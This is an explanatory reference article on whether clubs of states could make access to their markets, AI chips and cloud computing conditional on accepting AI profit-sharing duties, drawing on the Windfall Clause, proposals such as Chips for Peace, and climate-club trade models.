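# Conditioning market, chip and cloud access on adherence to AI sharing commitments

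## What is an AI sharing commitment, and why does it not bind outsiders?

An AI sharing commitment is a promise, made before anyone knows who will lead in artificial intelligence, to give others part of what very advanced AI brings its developers. The promise may cover money, computing power or use of the AI systems themselves. Companies and states can both make one, and what they then owe is called their sharing duty. The worry behind these commitments is that if AI comes to do most of the work people are now paid to do, the income could end up with the shareholders and governments of the few countries where the leading developers are based.

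A sharing commitment is easiest to make while nobody knows who will win, because each developer is giving up part of a fortune it will probably never earn. Once one developer is visibly ahead, the same promise would cost it a great deal, so it has strong reason to refuse. But even an early commitment binds only those who made it. Developers and states that stay out are outsiders, and an outside developer that wins can keep everything.

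Governments could try to close that gap with a club, a group of states that reserves some advantage for its members. The club would set an access condition, under which a foreign developer could sell in member countries, buy their chips or rent their computers only if it or its home state accepted the sharing duty. Whether that could work depends first on what the duty is and who can owe it.

### The Windfall Clause

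The most detailed version is a contract for companies. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI developers bind themselves to donate part of any profit larger than any company in history has earned. Its rough threshold is an annual pre-tax profit of 1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. The company that agrees is the signatory, and the other party is a "distributor", an organisation that receives the money and spends it or passes it on.

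How much the signatory owes depends on its profit in that year, measured against the world economy. O’Keefe and colleagues offered this schedule as an illustration and not as a firm proposal:

| Annual profit as a share of gross world product | Share of the profit in that band which the signatory owes |
|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% |

The rates are marginal, like income tax bands, so each applies only to the profit inside its own band. A company with profits of 2% of gross world product would pay nothing on the first 0.1%, 1% on the next 0.9% and 20% on the remaining 1%. That comes to 0.209% of gross world product, or about a tenth of its profit. A company with profits of 1% of gross world product would owe less than a hundredth of its profit.

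When the proposal came out, the state oil company Saudi Aramco was the only firm whose profits reached the second band. Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06% of gross world product. The small 1% payments in the second band are meant to make it hard for a company to argue later that it never intended to be bound, and to give the distributor practice before the sums become enormous.

The proposal is much vaguer about who ultimately gets the money. O'Keefe and colleagues treated worldwide distribution as the sensible default, but left open whether every state should receive an equal share, whether shares should depend on population, and whether poorer countries should come first. They wanted the distributor to be accountable, and suggested electing some of its managers or letting individuals sue over how it handles the fund.

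O'Keefe and colleagues thought a court would enforce the clause, at least in the United States. If the distributor takes on duties in return, such as setting up programmes or publicising the gift, the clause is an ordinary contract. If it gives nothing back, American courts can still enforce a promise that the promiser should have expected others to rely on, and they have traditionally been generous towards charitable pledges. Directors' duties to shareholders need not rule out giving away a fifth of a vast profit if the decision is judged by its expected cost on the day of signing, when a windfall is a remote possibility. The legal case is plausible, but no court has tested it on anything of this size.

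### What a company can owe, and what only a state can

Money is one of several things a developer or a state might share. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, sorted the options into three forms:

- *Resources* for building AI: computing power, data, skilled people, and information about how developers train their systems.
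- *Access* to finished systems, whether through an app, through a programming interface that lets other software call the model, or by publishing the model for anyone to download.
- *Financial proceeds*, such as a part of company profits or of tax revenue.

Money is the most flexible form, since the recipient can spend it on computing, AI subscriptions or something else. The other two forms depend on what the recipient already has. Chips do little for a country without engineers to use them, and about a third of the world's people have no reliable internet connection. Price also limits access to AI services. In January 2025 ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month everywhere, so a year's subscription came to at least a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries.

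A company can commit to any of the three using what it controls. It can pledge a share of its profits or stock, cut its prices in poor countries, give away time on its own computers, or publish its training methods. But only a state can tax every AI company on its territory and send part of the revenue abroad, or grant an export licence for chips that its own law restricts. A company's promise to supply chips or access abroad therefore depends on its government's permission.

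State promises carry their own risk, since voters at home may not want to pay for them. The United Nations has long had a target for rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in foreign aid. Dennis and colleagues noted that only five of 31 countries in the OECD, a grouping of mostly rich economies, exceeded it in 2023.

### Why outsiders owe nothing

A contract binds only the parties to it. Two companies can agree to pay a third person, and in many legal systems that person can then sue for the money, but they cannot oblige a third company to pay. If one developer signs the Windfall Clause and its rival does not, the rival owes nothing under it, however large its profits.

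A rival that stays out contributes nothing, and staying out may also help it win. Investors choosing between two developers with equal prospects should prefer the one that will not give away part of its profit. O'Keefe and colleagues wrote that a clause might not be worth pursuing if it had unavoidable perverse incentives. They tentatively proposed paying the distributor in shares and letting the company sell new investors stock with a prior claim on the windfall. That would protect new investors, but a company that raises most of its capital after signing could end up with most of its stock exempt from the duty to share. They also accepted that a company should become less willing to sign as its chance of a windfall rises, which implies that the developers who matter most are the most likely to stay out.

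Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, found a related problem in a mathematical model of an AI race. Developers in the model can go faster by spending less on safety, and a careless winner may cause a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. A pledge to give away part of the prize narrows the gap between winning and losing, so developers skimp less on safety. But developers that don't sign the pledge also benefit from it, so each has some reason to leave signing to the others.

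Bova and colleagues borrowed a solution from assurance contracts, which take effect only when enough people have joined. In their version, a winner pays only if every competitor has signed. A developer that signs therefore doesn't risk being the only one to pay, and signing makes sense for any developer that prefers a world where all join to one where none do. But a single refusal releases everybody, so if the race includes a military laboratory or a foreign company that will not sign under any terms, this version of the clause never takes effect.

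States are in much the same position under international law. Under article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 agreement that sets out how treaties work, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without its consent. Under article 35, a non-party takes on an obligation only if the treaty's parties intend it and the non-party expressly accepts it in writing. Under article 36, a non-party can acquire a right if the parties intend to give it one, and the law presumes that it agrees unless it indicates otherwise. So a group of states could write a treaty that gives Kenya a share of an AI fund without Kenya signing anything, but they could not use it to make China or the United States pay into the fund without their written acceptance.

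Members can still pass laws for developers on their own soil, but this leaves a gap for developers whose home state has not joined. Access conditions are meant to give that state a reason to agree, without changing the rule about consent. It can still refuse, but it loses the trade if it does.

### What developers and states have promised so far

Very little that exists in late 2026 would count as a binding sharing commitment, and the part with the strongest legal basis is a block of shares. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and in 2019 adopted a "capped-profit" structure, in which investor returns above a high limit would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. This was the closest real example of a Windfall Clause, and Dennis and colleagues found no other company in the AI supply chain whose structure required it to distribute profits above a threshold.

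OpenAI replaced the arrangement in the autumn of 2025. *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) described this as opening the way to significant resources for the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation. The nonprofit holds ordinary equity, which OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* valued at about $130 billion, and receives more shares if the company's value passes a milestone. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, put the stake at 26% and quoted the milestone as a more than tenfold rise in the share price after 15 years. The same post complained that the nonprofit had previously held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion. If that is right, the change reduced the nonprofit's claim on a windfall.

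The OpenAI Foundation owns its stake, so it does not rely on anyone's goodwill to keep it. It has also announced a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and to what it calls AI resilience, and expects to invest at least $1 billion within a year. But these are a charity's plans for its own money, and another country could not collect them as a debt.

In October 2026, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new fund, subject to a stockholder vote (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board may add a further 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. The growing share looks a little like the rising bands of the Windfall Clause, except that the increases are at the board's discretion and Anthropic wholly owns the fund. The company has said it might explore large donations to nonprofits or payments to "specific populations". In *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies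 are sketching plans*, an Associated Press report by Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), the accounting scholar Brian Mittendorf described the announcement as more an intention for the future than a present act, which seems fair. Anthropic's seven co-founders have also pledged to donate 80% of their wealth (Fortune, 2026), but those pledges are personal and the company owes nothing under them.

Other ideas are still proposals. In April 2026 OpenAI suggested a "Public Wealth Fund" that would hold a stake in AI-driven growth across many companies and pay the returns directly to people. Pollard and Grantham-Philips found that the companies had not yet decided how their schemes would work or who would choose the beneficiaries.

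These offers to share the proceeds are different from the safety promises that developers have made to governments, though the two are easy to confuse. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment with the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point safety plan built around independent audits and internal controls.

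No treaty obliges a state to share a windfall, though states have offered aid. In 2023 Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners committed £80 million to AI-driven development in Africa. That sum is fixed, so it would not grow if one of the donor countries came to host a company earning 2% of the world's output.

### The three levers

To change this, a club would need to control something outsiders want, and the three obvious candidates are access to its members' markets, AI chips and rented computing. Each government decides who may sell in its own market, so the club's leverage over a developer depends on how much of the developer's revenue comes from member countries. AI chips are the specialised processors used to train and run large models. Single companies dominate some stages of their production, including the Dutch firm ASML in the machines that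 print the circuits and the American firm Nvidia in design. The United States has needed the cooperation of Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to restrict exports to China. Compute providers rent out computing from their data centres under the laws of the countries where they operate. They can cut off a customer at any time, whereas a chip is hard to get back once it has shipped.

No group of countries now requires others to share the benefits of AI in return for market, chip or cloud access. The closest proposal is Chips for Peace, a 2024 plan for the United States and its allies to use their control over the chip supply to regulate AI and share its benefits. The United States attaches conditions to its chip exports, but these do not include a promise to share AI profits.

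## What AI clubs have been proposed, and would members have to share?

Most proposed AI clubs are meant mainly to prevent dangerous AI, and only secondarily to settle who gets the money. Under these proposals, a state keeps its access to trade or chips by regulating AI properly, and sharing is mostly a reason to join. But many of the same mechanisms could be used to enforce a duty to share.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

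*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would inspect governments and certify those that had written agreed safety standards into law and could enforce them. Each state's own regulator would deal with the companies. In one version, the standards require licences for the largest AI models, the firms that train them and data centres with more than about 1,000 high-end chips. Those data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers.

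The model comes partly from aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines, but individual governments impose the penalties. If American regulators find that a country falls short of the agency's standards, they can bar its airlines from operating in the United States. China and the European Union have related policies, so a country that wants its airlines to fly to the biggest markets has to meet at least some of the standards.

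Trager and colleagues proposed certifying states partly to protect secrets. International inspectors working inside a leading developer might learn techniques that rival governments want, and a national regulator is less likely to pass them on. A small state without the staff to monitor its companies could ask the international body to do it.

Two trade bans would give the certificate its value. Members would refuse imports whose supply chains contain AI from an uncertified place, which could cover a product merely designed with such AI. They could also refuse to export chips and other AI inputs to uncertified states. The import ban looks hard to police, and Trager and colleagues accepted that software is harder to control than physical goods. Their proposal leaves out AI that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services, and an appendix discusses whether the bans comply with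 trade law.

They pointed to the Financial Action Task Force as evidence that this sort of pressure works. It publishes lists of countries with weak laws against money laundering, and the share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. The figures don't show how much of the rise came from outside pressure, but they suggest that many states will rewrite their financial laws to meet an international standard, though this asks less of them than sharing their income would.

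### Why members would enforce the bans, and how the club could unravel

Trade penalties often fail because each government would rather leave the punishing to others. If Brazil lost its certificate, for example, each member that stopped buying Brazilian AI would bear a cost, while all the members would benefit from the rule being enforced.

Trager and colleagues suggested making enforcement part of the test for certification. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a short summary of the plan by Trager, Kreps and Harack, made the import ban a required standard and the chip ban a possible second one. If Japan then kept buying from Brazil, Japan would fail the test too, and the other members would have to stop buying from Japan. Japan could therefore lose more by ignoring the rule than by applying it. Members who disliked the bans would have to act together to change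 the standards, and the difficulty of doing so would help keep the bans in force.

The same rule makes the club fragile. If the United States left, every remaining member would have to ban American AI or lose its own certificate. A country that did more AI trade with the United States than with all the other members combined would probably leave too. The club's market would then shrink, making membership less valuable to other countries considering leaving. Trager and colleagues thought the exit of a few key markets might set off such a cascade. If the club survived, it would fall back to a weaker version in which it only asks states to adopt the bans. The researchers also expected the strict version to need more political will at the start. Because so many leading developers are in the United States, the club would depend heavily on the US government staying in.

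Very little of the plan is about sharing. The new organisation, or a separate one, would also help spread safe AI technology and broaden access to its benefits, but a state could pass the certification test without sharing anything.

### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, came closer to a club with a sharing duty, having been the lead author of the Windfall Clause four years earlier. The name recalls President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which offered the peaceful uses of nuclear energy alongside controls on weapons. Members of the club would make three commitments:

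- *Safety regulation.* Each member would hold the most advanced AI systems on its territory to common standards against catastrophic risks.
- *Benefit-sharing.* Members would spread the gains from safe systems widely, especially to states that would otherwise miss out.
- *Nonproliferation.* Members would stop outsiders from developing or obtaining high-risk systems, using export controls on chips and possibly on cloud computing and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

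Each commitment is meant to make the others easier to keep. A country's share of the benefits compensates it for the burdens of regulation and export controls. The export controls stop outsiders from undercutting members by building the same systems without the safety rules. Regulation is supposed to ensure that the systems members share are safe.

Member states that stand to gain most from advanced AI would have to share by contributing to programmes for the other members, especially those in the Global South. O'Keefe did not say how much they would owe, and wrote that we are far from knowing what a fair and attractive scheme would look like. He wanted the likely recipients to lead its design. They might choose cash, training, cheaper use of AI models, help adapting the models to local needs, or computing capacity reserved for running them. The offer would have to be generous, because China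 might provide technology with fewer conditions.

A state that broke the safety standards would risk being expelled and losing access to advanced AI hardware and software. That threat is serious for a country that imports its chips, but much less so for the United States, which designs most of them, is home to the leading developers and would probably owe the most. The allies would have some leverage through ASML's machines and Taiwan's factories, which make most of the advanced chips. But the United States would lead the club under O'Keefe's proposal, and an alliance is unlikely to expel its leader for paying too little.

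He was more worried about the recipients. A state could join, collect chips and model weights, and then leave and use them to build the systems the club was trying to keep from outsiders. Sharing therefore has to help the recipient without giving it the means to defect. The forms of sharing that are safest for the donor are often the least secure for the recipient. Access through a programming interface is safer for the donor than sharing weights, because the donor can switch off access but can't recall a copied set of weights. But a country whose hospitals and schools rely on a service that Washington can cut off has not gained much independence.

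*Seizing Global AI Regulation*, a comment on the proposal in Harvard Law School's JOLT Digest, supported it but asked what the United States would gain by sharing its best technology. The comment warned that poorer states might use the technology without contributing, or even turn it against the donors. The free-riding complaint is a little unfair, because recipients would contribute by regulating AI and keeping chips away from outsiders. The comment also raised an objection that is harder to answer, that countries left out of the club could form a rival coalition if they later learn to make their own chips.

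### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a similar scheme covering only chips. Under the Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that failed the safeguards of a new International AI Agency. A state that failed could correct its regulation and ask again. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly stops its parties from exporting nuclear material to states that do not comply with the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

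This agency, unlike the body Trager and colleagues proposed, would monitor particular firms and data centres, and might eventually inspect them. The agreement also needs fewer founders. Belfield thought the United States and the four partners in its existing chip controls would be enough. The relevant chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so most buyers of electronics would notice nothing. The chips also go out of date within a few years, so a country could not stockpile them and then ignore the rules.

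Belfield expected some states to smuggle chips, develop their own or find ways to train AI with less computing power. He also thought large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent the restrictions, much as many states resent the nuclear treaty for allowing only some countries a dangerous technology. He acknowledged that China might see the agreement as another hostile act, but argued that American export controls already cut it off from advanced chips and that the agreement would at least offer it a way to regain access.

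The new agency would also promote research and spread the benefits of AI, which might include training people and helping countries build computing infrastructure. But a state would qualify for chips by meeting the safeguards, whether or not it shared anything.

### Later proposals

More recent designs have kept the emphasis on safety. In a Machine Intelligence Research Institute report, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to halt progress towards AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. The United States and China would jointly lead the coalition, which would remove the most obvious rival bloc. Members would have to accept a ban on the largest training runs and on some kinds of research. Other states that joined would receive benefits such as security and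 the use of AI infrastructure for permitted purposes. Those that refused could face economic sanctions and lose their supply of chips.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposed building the condition into the hardware. Chip makers would add tamper-resistant modules that auditors could check, and in return governments would let the chip makers sell in more countries. Even a hostile buyer would have to work within the chip's limits. This could spare the club some arguments with foreign governments about safety, but it would do little to enforce sharing. Even if a module limits what somebody does with a chip, it cannot detect whether their government has passed on part of a windfall.

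| Design | Access to what? | On what condition? | Who decides? | Who pays for sharing? | Who receives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictional certification (Trager and colleagues) | Members' markets, and possibly their chips | Safety regulation, and possibly enforcing the bans | An international body certifies; members apply the bans | Not settled | States generally, including developing ones |
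| Chips for Peace (O'Keefe) | Advanced AI hardware and software | Safety regulation, export controls and, for some members, sharing | Member states, with inspections and peer review | States that gain most from AI | Mainly members in the Global South |
| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Large numbers of the most advanced chips | Meeting the agency's safeguards | An international agency checks; exporting states withhold chips | Not settled | States generally |
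| Superintelligence halt (Scher and colleagues) | AI infrastructure, security and normal trade | Accepting limits on AI training and research | A council led by the United States and China | The coalition | States that join |

Only Chips for Peace names a group of states that would have to pay.

### The clubs that governments have started

Two actual groupings formed while these proposals were still unimplemented, and neither requires its members to share a windfall. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to data centres. According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), it grew from seven signatories to 25 by August 2026, and 35 countries signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement. That statement, whose text Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published, supports "pro-growth" regulation, whereas the academic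 designs call for strict safety rules.

Pax Silica is also a loose arrangement. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted in March that it aimed to give trusted partners the full range of AI technology and so far had no licensing requirement. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, reported criticism that it is non-binding and unfocused and leaves out Canada and Mexico. According to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), the United States and nine partners signed another declaration under the initiative in November 2026, setting up five working groups but imposing no immediate trade restrictions. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* described the approach as transactional and said members were chosen for what they can contribute. Kazakhstan, for example, brought minerals.

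The nearest thing to an access condition would limit which other initiatives members could join. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post (2026) described a draft American letter telling countries that they could not belong to both Pax Silica and initiatives whose expectations conflict with it. An official made clear that this meant China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both. Reuters could not establish when the letter would go out or whether officials would change it first.

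China's organisation presents itself as a way of sharing AI. Its founding agreement, which 29 countries signed in July 2026, aims to make AI serve all humanity, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Xi Jinping also promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). These places, which average 1,000 a year and are offered at China's discretion, are a modest incentive to join.

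### What would make sharing the price of access

A reward and a sharing duty differ mostly in who has to give something up. Kenya, for example, might join a club and regulate its data centres in return for cheap access to AI models. Such a reward appeals most to states with little AI of their own. A sharing duty targets the state whose company might one day earn 2% of the world's output. That state must agree to hand over part of the profit, and it loses access if it refuses.

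To turn a safety club into a sharing club, members would first need a rule that somebody can check. A certificate could require each state to have a law that taxes AI profits above a threshold and sends a fixed part abroad, perhaps at the rates in the Windfall Clause. This would fit fairly well with the system Trager and colleagues proposed, in which inspectors check what a state's law says and whether the state can enforce it. But a safety regulator does visible work every year, while a windfall tax might collect nothing for a decade. A state could pass every inspection and still refuse to make the first large payment when it fell due.

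Inspectors could check whether members were making small, regular contributions. Belfield mentioned that France's national AI commission had suggested a "1% AI" solidarity mechanism to fund computing infrastructure in developing countries. A club could make a similar payment a condition of membership now and raise it if profits grew.

The penalty would also have to apply to non-payment, and to founders as well as later members. This may be the hardest change. Trager and colleagues considered giving the states with the most advanced AI industries extra influence over their organisation, to help keep powerful countries involved. In a sharing club, this would give the states that owe the most a lot of influence over how much they owe.

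Members would also have less reason to enforce a sharing rule than a safety rule. Belfield expected chip-producing states to refuse exports to a badly regulated country because unsafe AI built there could harm them. A country that keeps its AI profits doesn't harm them directly in this way. A member that still bought that country's products would get useful AI and risk only its own share of the common fund, which might be nothing for a rich member. The clause that revokes the certificate of a state that fails to enforce the bans therefore matters even more for sharing than for safety.

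Finally, the club would have to decide whether to share money with people in non-member states. If only members benefit, the money is an extra reason to join, but people in countries that stay out get nothing, including those who had no say in the decision. If everyone benefits, a poor state can collect its share without joining, and the club has to rely on access to markets, chips and computing alone to bring outsiders in. Sharing with everyone is closer to the purpose of the Windfall Clause, but it gives up the reward that was meant to make the other demands in Chips for Peace acceptable.

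## When does a penalty on outsiders make them join?

The best-developed theory of how large a penalty must be before outsiders join comes from climate economics. Governments face a similar problem there, because many would rather let other countries cut emissions than do it themselves. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, asked whether a small tariff on countries that stay out would lead them to join.

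### Why voluntary coalitions stay small

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, so a country that pays to cut its emissions gets only a fraction of the benefit. It can instead free-ride, which means benefiting from other countries' cuts without making its own. Nordhaus calculated that a self-interested country would set a carbon price equal to the worldwide damage from a tonne multiplied by its share of the world economy. If a tonne does $25 of damage, a country with a tenth of world output would charge $2.50. Given the sizes of real economies, the average price would be about 12% of the efficient price.

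A small treaty can achieve more than countries acting alone. *Boon or Bane?* (Hagen and Schneider, 2017) uses a simple model that shows why, and also why the treaty stops working as more countries join. Suppose each unit of emission cuts is worth 1 to every country, and making *q* units of cuts costs a country half of *q* squared. A country acting alone makes one unit. In a coalition, each member also counts the benefit to the other members, so four members make four units each, at a cost of 8 each.

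If one of the four leaves, it goes back to cutting one unit at a cost of 0.5 and saves 7.5. The other three reduce their cuts to three units each, so the world total falls from 16 to 10 and the leaver loses 6, which still leaves it better off. In a coalition of two, leaving saves only 1.5 and loses 2, so both members stay. At three, the gain and the loss are equal. Any larger coalition loses members, however many countries there are in the world. Nordhaus called this the "small coalition paradox".

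The remaining members could punish a country that leaves by emitting more themselves, but they would suffer too. Nordhaus called this an internal penalty, because it uses only the choices countries already make about emissions. An external penalty works through some other relationship. For example, members of a whaling treaty might tax imports from a country that refuses to protect whales. Access conditions for AI would be external penalties, since they would use a country's need for chips or customers to influence what it does with its AI profits.

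Nordhaus gave four conditions for a successful club. Members need something like a public good to share, and each must be better off even after paying its dues. They must be able to exclude or penalise outsiders at fairly low cost to themselves. Finally, no member should want to leave.

### What a small tariff changes

In the club Nordhaus proposed, each member keeps its carbon price at or above an agreed minimum, and all members charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from outsiders. He tested 44 versions of the club in a model that divides the world into 15 regions, some of them single countries. The versions combined four carbon prices, from $12.50 to $100 a tonne, with 11 tariff rates, from zero to 10%.

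For each version, a computer program began with a set of members and picked regions at random to join or leave. It kept the change if every region that moved was better off, and stopped when it could find no group of regions that would all be better off moving. Nordhaus assumed that governments care only about their own national income and that outsiders do not retaliate.

With no tariff, nobody joined at any carbon price. The coalition also collapsed every time the model started from the membership of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, which had no penalty for staying out.

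Nordhaus gave the example of the United States deciding whether to join a club of all the other rich countries, with a carbon price of $25. The figures are in billions of dollars a year:

| | Joins, no tariff | Stays out, no tariff | Joins, 4% tariff | Stays out, 4% tariff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 | −11.9 | −0.3 |
| Climate damage avoided | 10.7 | 7.3 | 10.7 | 7.3 |
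| Effect of tariffs | 0 | 0 | 36.7 | −15.6 |
| Total | −1.2 | 7.0 | 35.5 | −8.6 |

The United States loses $8.2 billion a year by joining if there is no tariff on outsiders, but gains $44.1 billion if there is a 4% tariff. Most of the change comes from the $36.7 billion it would make by taxing imports from countries still outside. A large importer can gain from a modest tariff because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep its business. That income would shrink as more countries joined, but avoiding the $15.6 billion penalty for staying out would by itself outweigh the $8.2 billion loss.

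At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, tariffs of 2% or more brought in nearly every country. At $50, a 5% tariff achieved over 90% of the possible gains. At $100, most countries stayed out and paid the tariff, and even a 10% tariff did not bring them all in.

The cost of joining rises steeply with the carbon price, but the loss from a given tariff does not. The penalty is also weaker when the club is small, because an outsider can still trade freely with most of the world. Membership also varied by country. Canada joined in 88% of the versions with a tariff, while South Africa, whose economy produces a lot of carbon for its size, joined in 45%.

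### Why a threat does more than a charge

Instead of threatening outsiders, a club could charge for the carbon in imported goods, as the European Union now does. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, compared the two approaches in a more detailed trade model, with 19 countries and regions and 18 industries. They first let each government set the domestic carbon tax that suited it best, then added the best possible border taxes. The border taxes cut global emissions by a further 1.3%. A globally optimal carbon tax would have cut them by a further 37.6%, so border taxes achieved only 3.4% of that reduction.

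They gave three reasons. A border tax based on the average emissions of a country's whole industry gives a single factory no incentive to cut its own emissions. The tax also misses goods that never cross a border, and over 80% of the emissions from production come from industries that trade little. Finally, when border taxes reduce demand for fossil fuels, fuel gets cheaper and countries without a carbon tax burn more of it.

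In the club version, the founders move first and the other countries then decide whether to join. Members trade freely with each other, charge an agreed carbon price at home and put tariffs on outsiders, who retaliate with tariffs of their own. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour looked for the highest carbon price at which every country would still join:

| Founders | Highest price at which all join | Cut in global emissions | Share of the best possible cut |
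|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | $36 a tonne | 13.4% | 33% |
| European Union and United States | $53 a tonne | 18.6% | 45% |
| European Union, United States and China | $89 a tonne | 28.0% | 68% |

The threat works better because it changes what foreign governments do at home. A government that joins has to tax all its carbon, including the carbon in goods it never exports. If everybody joins, the members never have to impose the tariffs, so trade stays free. When the European Union and the United States start the club, their close trading partners, such as Canada and Turkey, join first. Each new member adds to the pressure on the rest, and Australia and India join last.

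The same reasoning partly applies to AI profits. A charge on a foreign developer's sales covers only its earnings in member countries, while an access condition could require it to share its worldwide profit. A border tax that doesn't reduce emissions has mostly failed, but a charge on AI sales raises money for the fund even if no government changes its policy. The 3.4% figure is therefore too pessimistic a guide to what a simple charge could do for sharing.

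### When outsiders retaliate

Nordhaus assumed that countries would amend trade law to allow the club's tariffs and forbid retaliation, which strongly favors the club. In his model, the United States would gain $23 billion a year as the only member of a club with a 2% tariff, because it could tax imports from every other country without facing tariffs in return. Hagen and Schneider allowed outsiders to respond with the same tariff. In their model, the United States would lose roughly $10 billion a year as the only member, and China about $30 billion.

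They found that with retaliation, tariffs weaken small clubs but still strengthen large ones. Members of a small club trade mostly with outsiders, so retaliation hits most of their exports. When the club is large, outsiders face tariffs nearly everywhere. Tariffs start to strengthen the club when it includes just over half of all countries in the simple version, and well above 50% of world output in the version based on real trade data. Having no club was also stable in every case with retaliation, so a club started by a few willing countries would not necessarily grow by itself.

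This seems to conflict with the finding that the European Union could start a successful club alone. The assumptions about founders probably explain part of the difference. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour assumed that the founders would keep to the rules while others decided whether to join, and checked only at the end that the founders had gained. Hagen and Schneider required every member to prefer staying to leaving at each size of the club. Their later summary, *Trade sanctions can harm cooperation on climate protection*, describes both Europe and the United States as indispensable. An AI club would probably depend on the United States in the same way.

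Bourany (2025), in *The Optimal Design of Climate Agreements*, also pointed out that a tariff can't take away more than a country gains from trade. The best club in that model has a carbon tax of $110 a tonne and a 50% tariff on outsiders, and it still leaves out Russia, other former Soviet countries, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Iran. These countries trade relatively little and would lose a lot of oil and gas income. When Bourany added tariffs on fossil fuels, every country joined. A penalty seems to work best when it targets whatever the outsider's income depends on, which for an AI developer would be its chips or its customers. Bourany also found that a large enough club could threaten to escalate a trade war until the remaining countries gave in.

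A gentler approach is to ask outsiders for less. In *Tiered Climate Clubs*, Iverson (2024) proposed that a small group of leading countries set a high carbon price for themselves and require everyone else to charge a fraction of it, just low enough that outsiders would comply rather than start a trade war. With the United States and the European Union as leaders, other countries would charge 43% of the leaders' price. Global emissions cuts would reach 32% of the efficient level, compared with 9% for an ordinary club of just those two. If the United States is "too big to punish", as Iverson also considered, the leaders could not hold each other to the higher price, and cuts would be about half as large.

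Outsiders can also adapt by trading with each other, and each new trade link makes exclusion a little less costly for them. The Harvard-China Project's *Carbon-Pricing Clubs Could Cut Global Emissions* (2026) described research in which outsiders adapt this way as carbon clubs grow, and retaliation could widen the split between members and outsiders.

### A joining condition for AI sharing

The same reasoning gives a rough rule for an AI sharing club. The rule and its figures are this reference's own illustration and do not come from a published model. An outsider joins if:

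**exclusion loss > (chance of winning × sharing duty) − expected receipts**

The exclusion loss is what the outsider would lose each year without access to the club's markets, chips or computing. The duty is what it would owe each year if it won the AI race. Expected receipts are the payments it would get from the fund only because it had joined, so they are zero if the fund also pays non-members. Under the rule, a 10% chance of owing $100 counts as a cost of $10.

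Suppose the duty is $250 billion a year, about what the Windfall Clause's illustrative rates would take from a winner with profits equal to 2% of a $120 trillion world economy. Suppose also that exclusion costs $10 billion a year, which is what Nordhaus estimated the United States would lose from a 2% tariff if it were the only country outside his club. Staying out would then cost far less than paying the duty, so expected receipts are zero.

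- An outsider with a 2% chance of winning expects to pay $5 billion a year. Exclusion would cost it more, so it joins.
- An outsider with a 10% chance expects to pay $25 billion a year. It stays out and accepts the $10 billion loss.

Developers with less than a 4% chance of owing anything would join the club, while those with a higher chance, whom the club most needs, would stay out. A $100 carbon price had a similar effect in Nordhaus's model because it was too high for the penalty on outsiders to make them join.

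The club could respond by raising the exclusion loss above $25 billion or, as in Iverson's approach, cutting the duty below $100 billion, though a lower duty would secure less from members. An outsider that gets nothing in return for joining will not join if it expects to pay more, on average, than it would lose by being excluded. A threatened loss of $10 billion a year can therefore secure at most $10 billion a year from it on average, however the club writes the formula.

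Payments from the fund could change this a good deal. If every possible winner has joined, the fund will collect $250 billion a year whoever wins. If it pays only members, in equal amounts per person, India, with nearly 18% of the world's people, would expect about $45 billion a year. Even with a 10% chance of hosting the winner, India would expect to receive more than it paid and would join without any threat.

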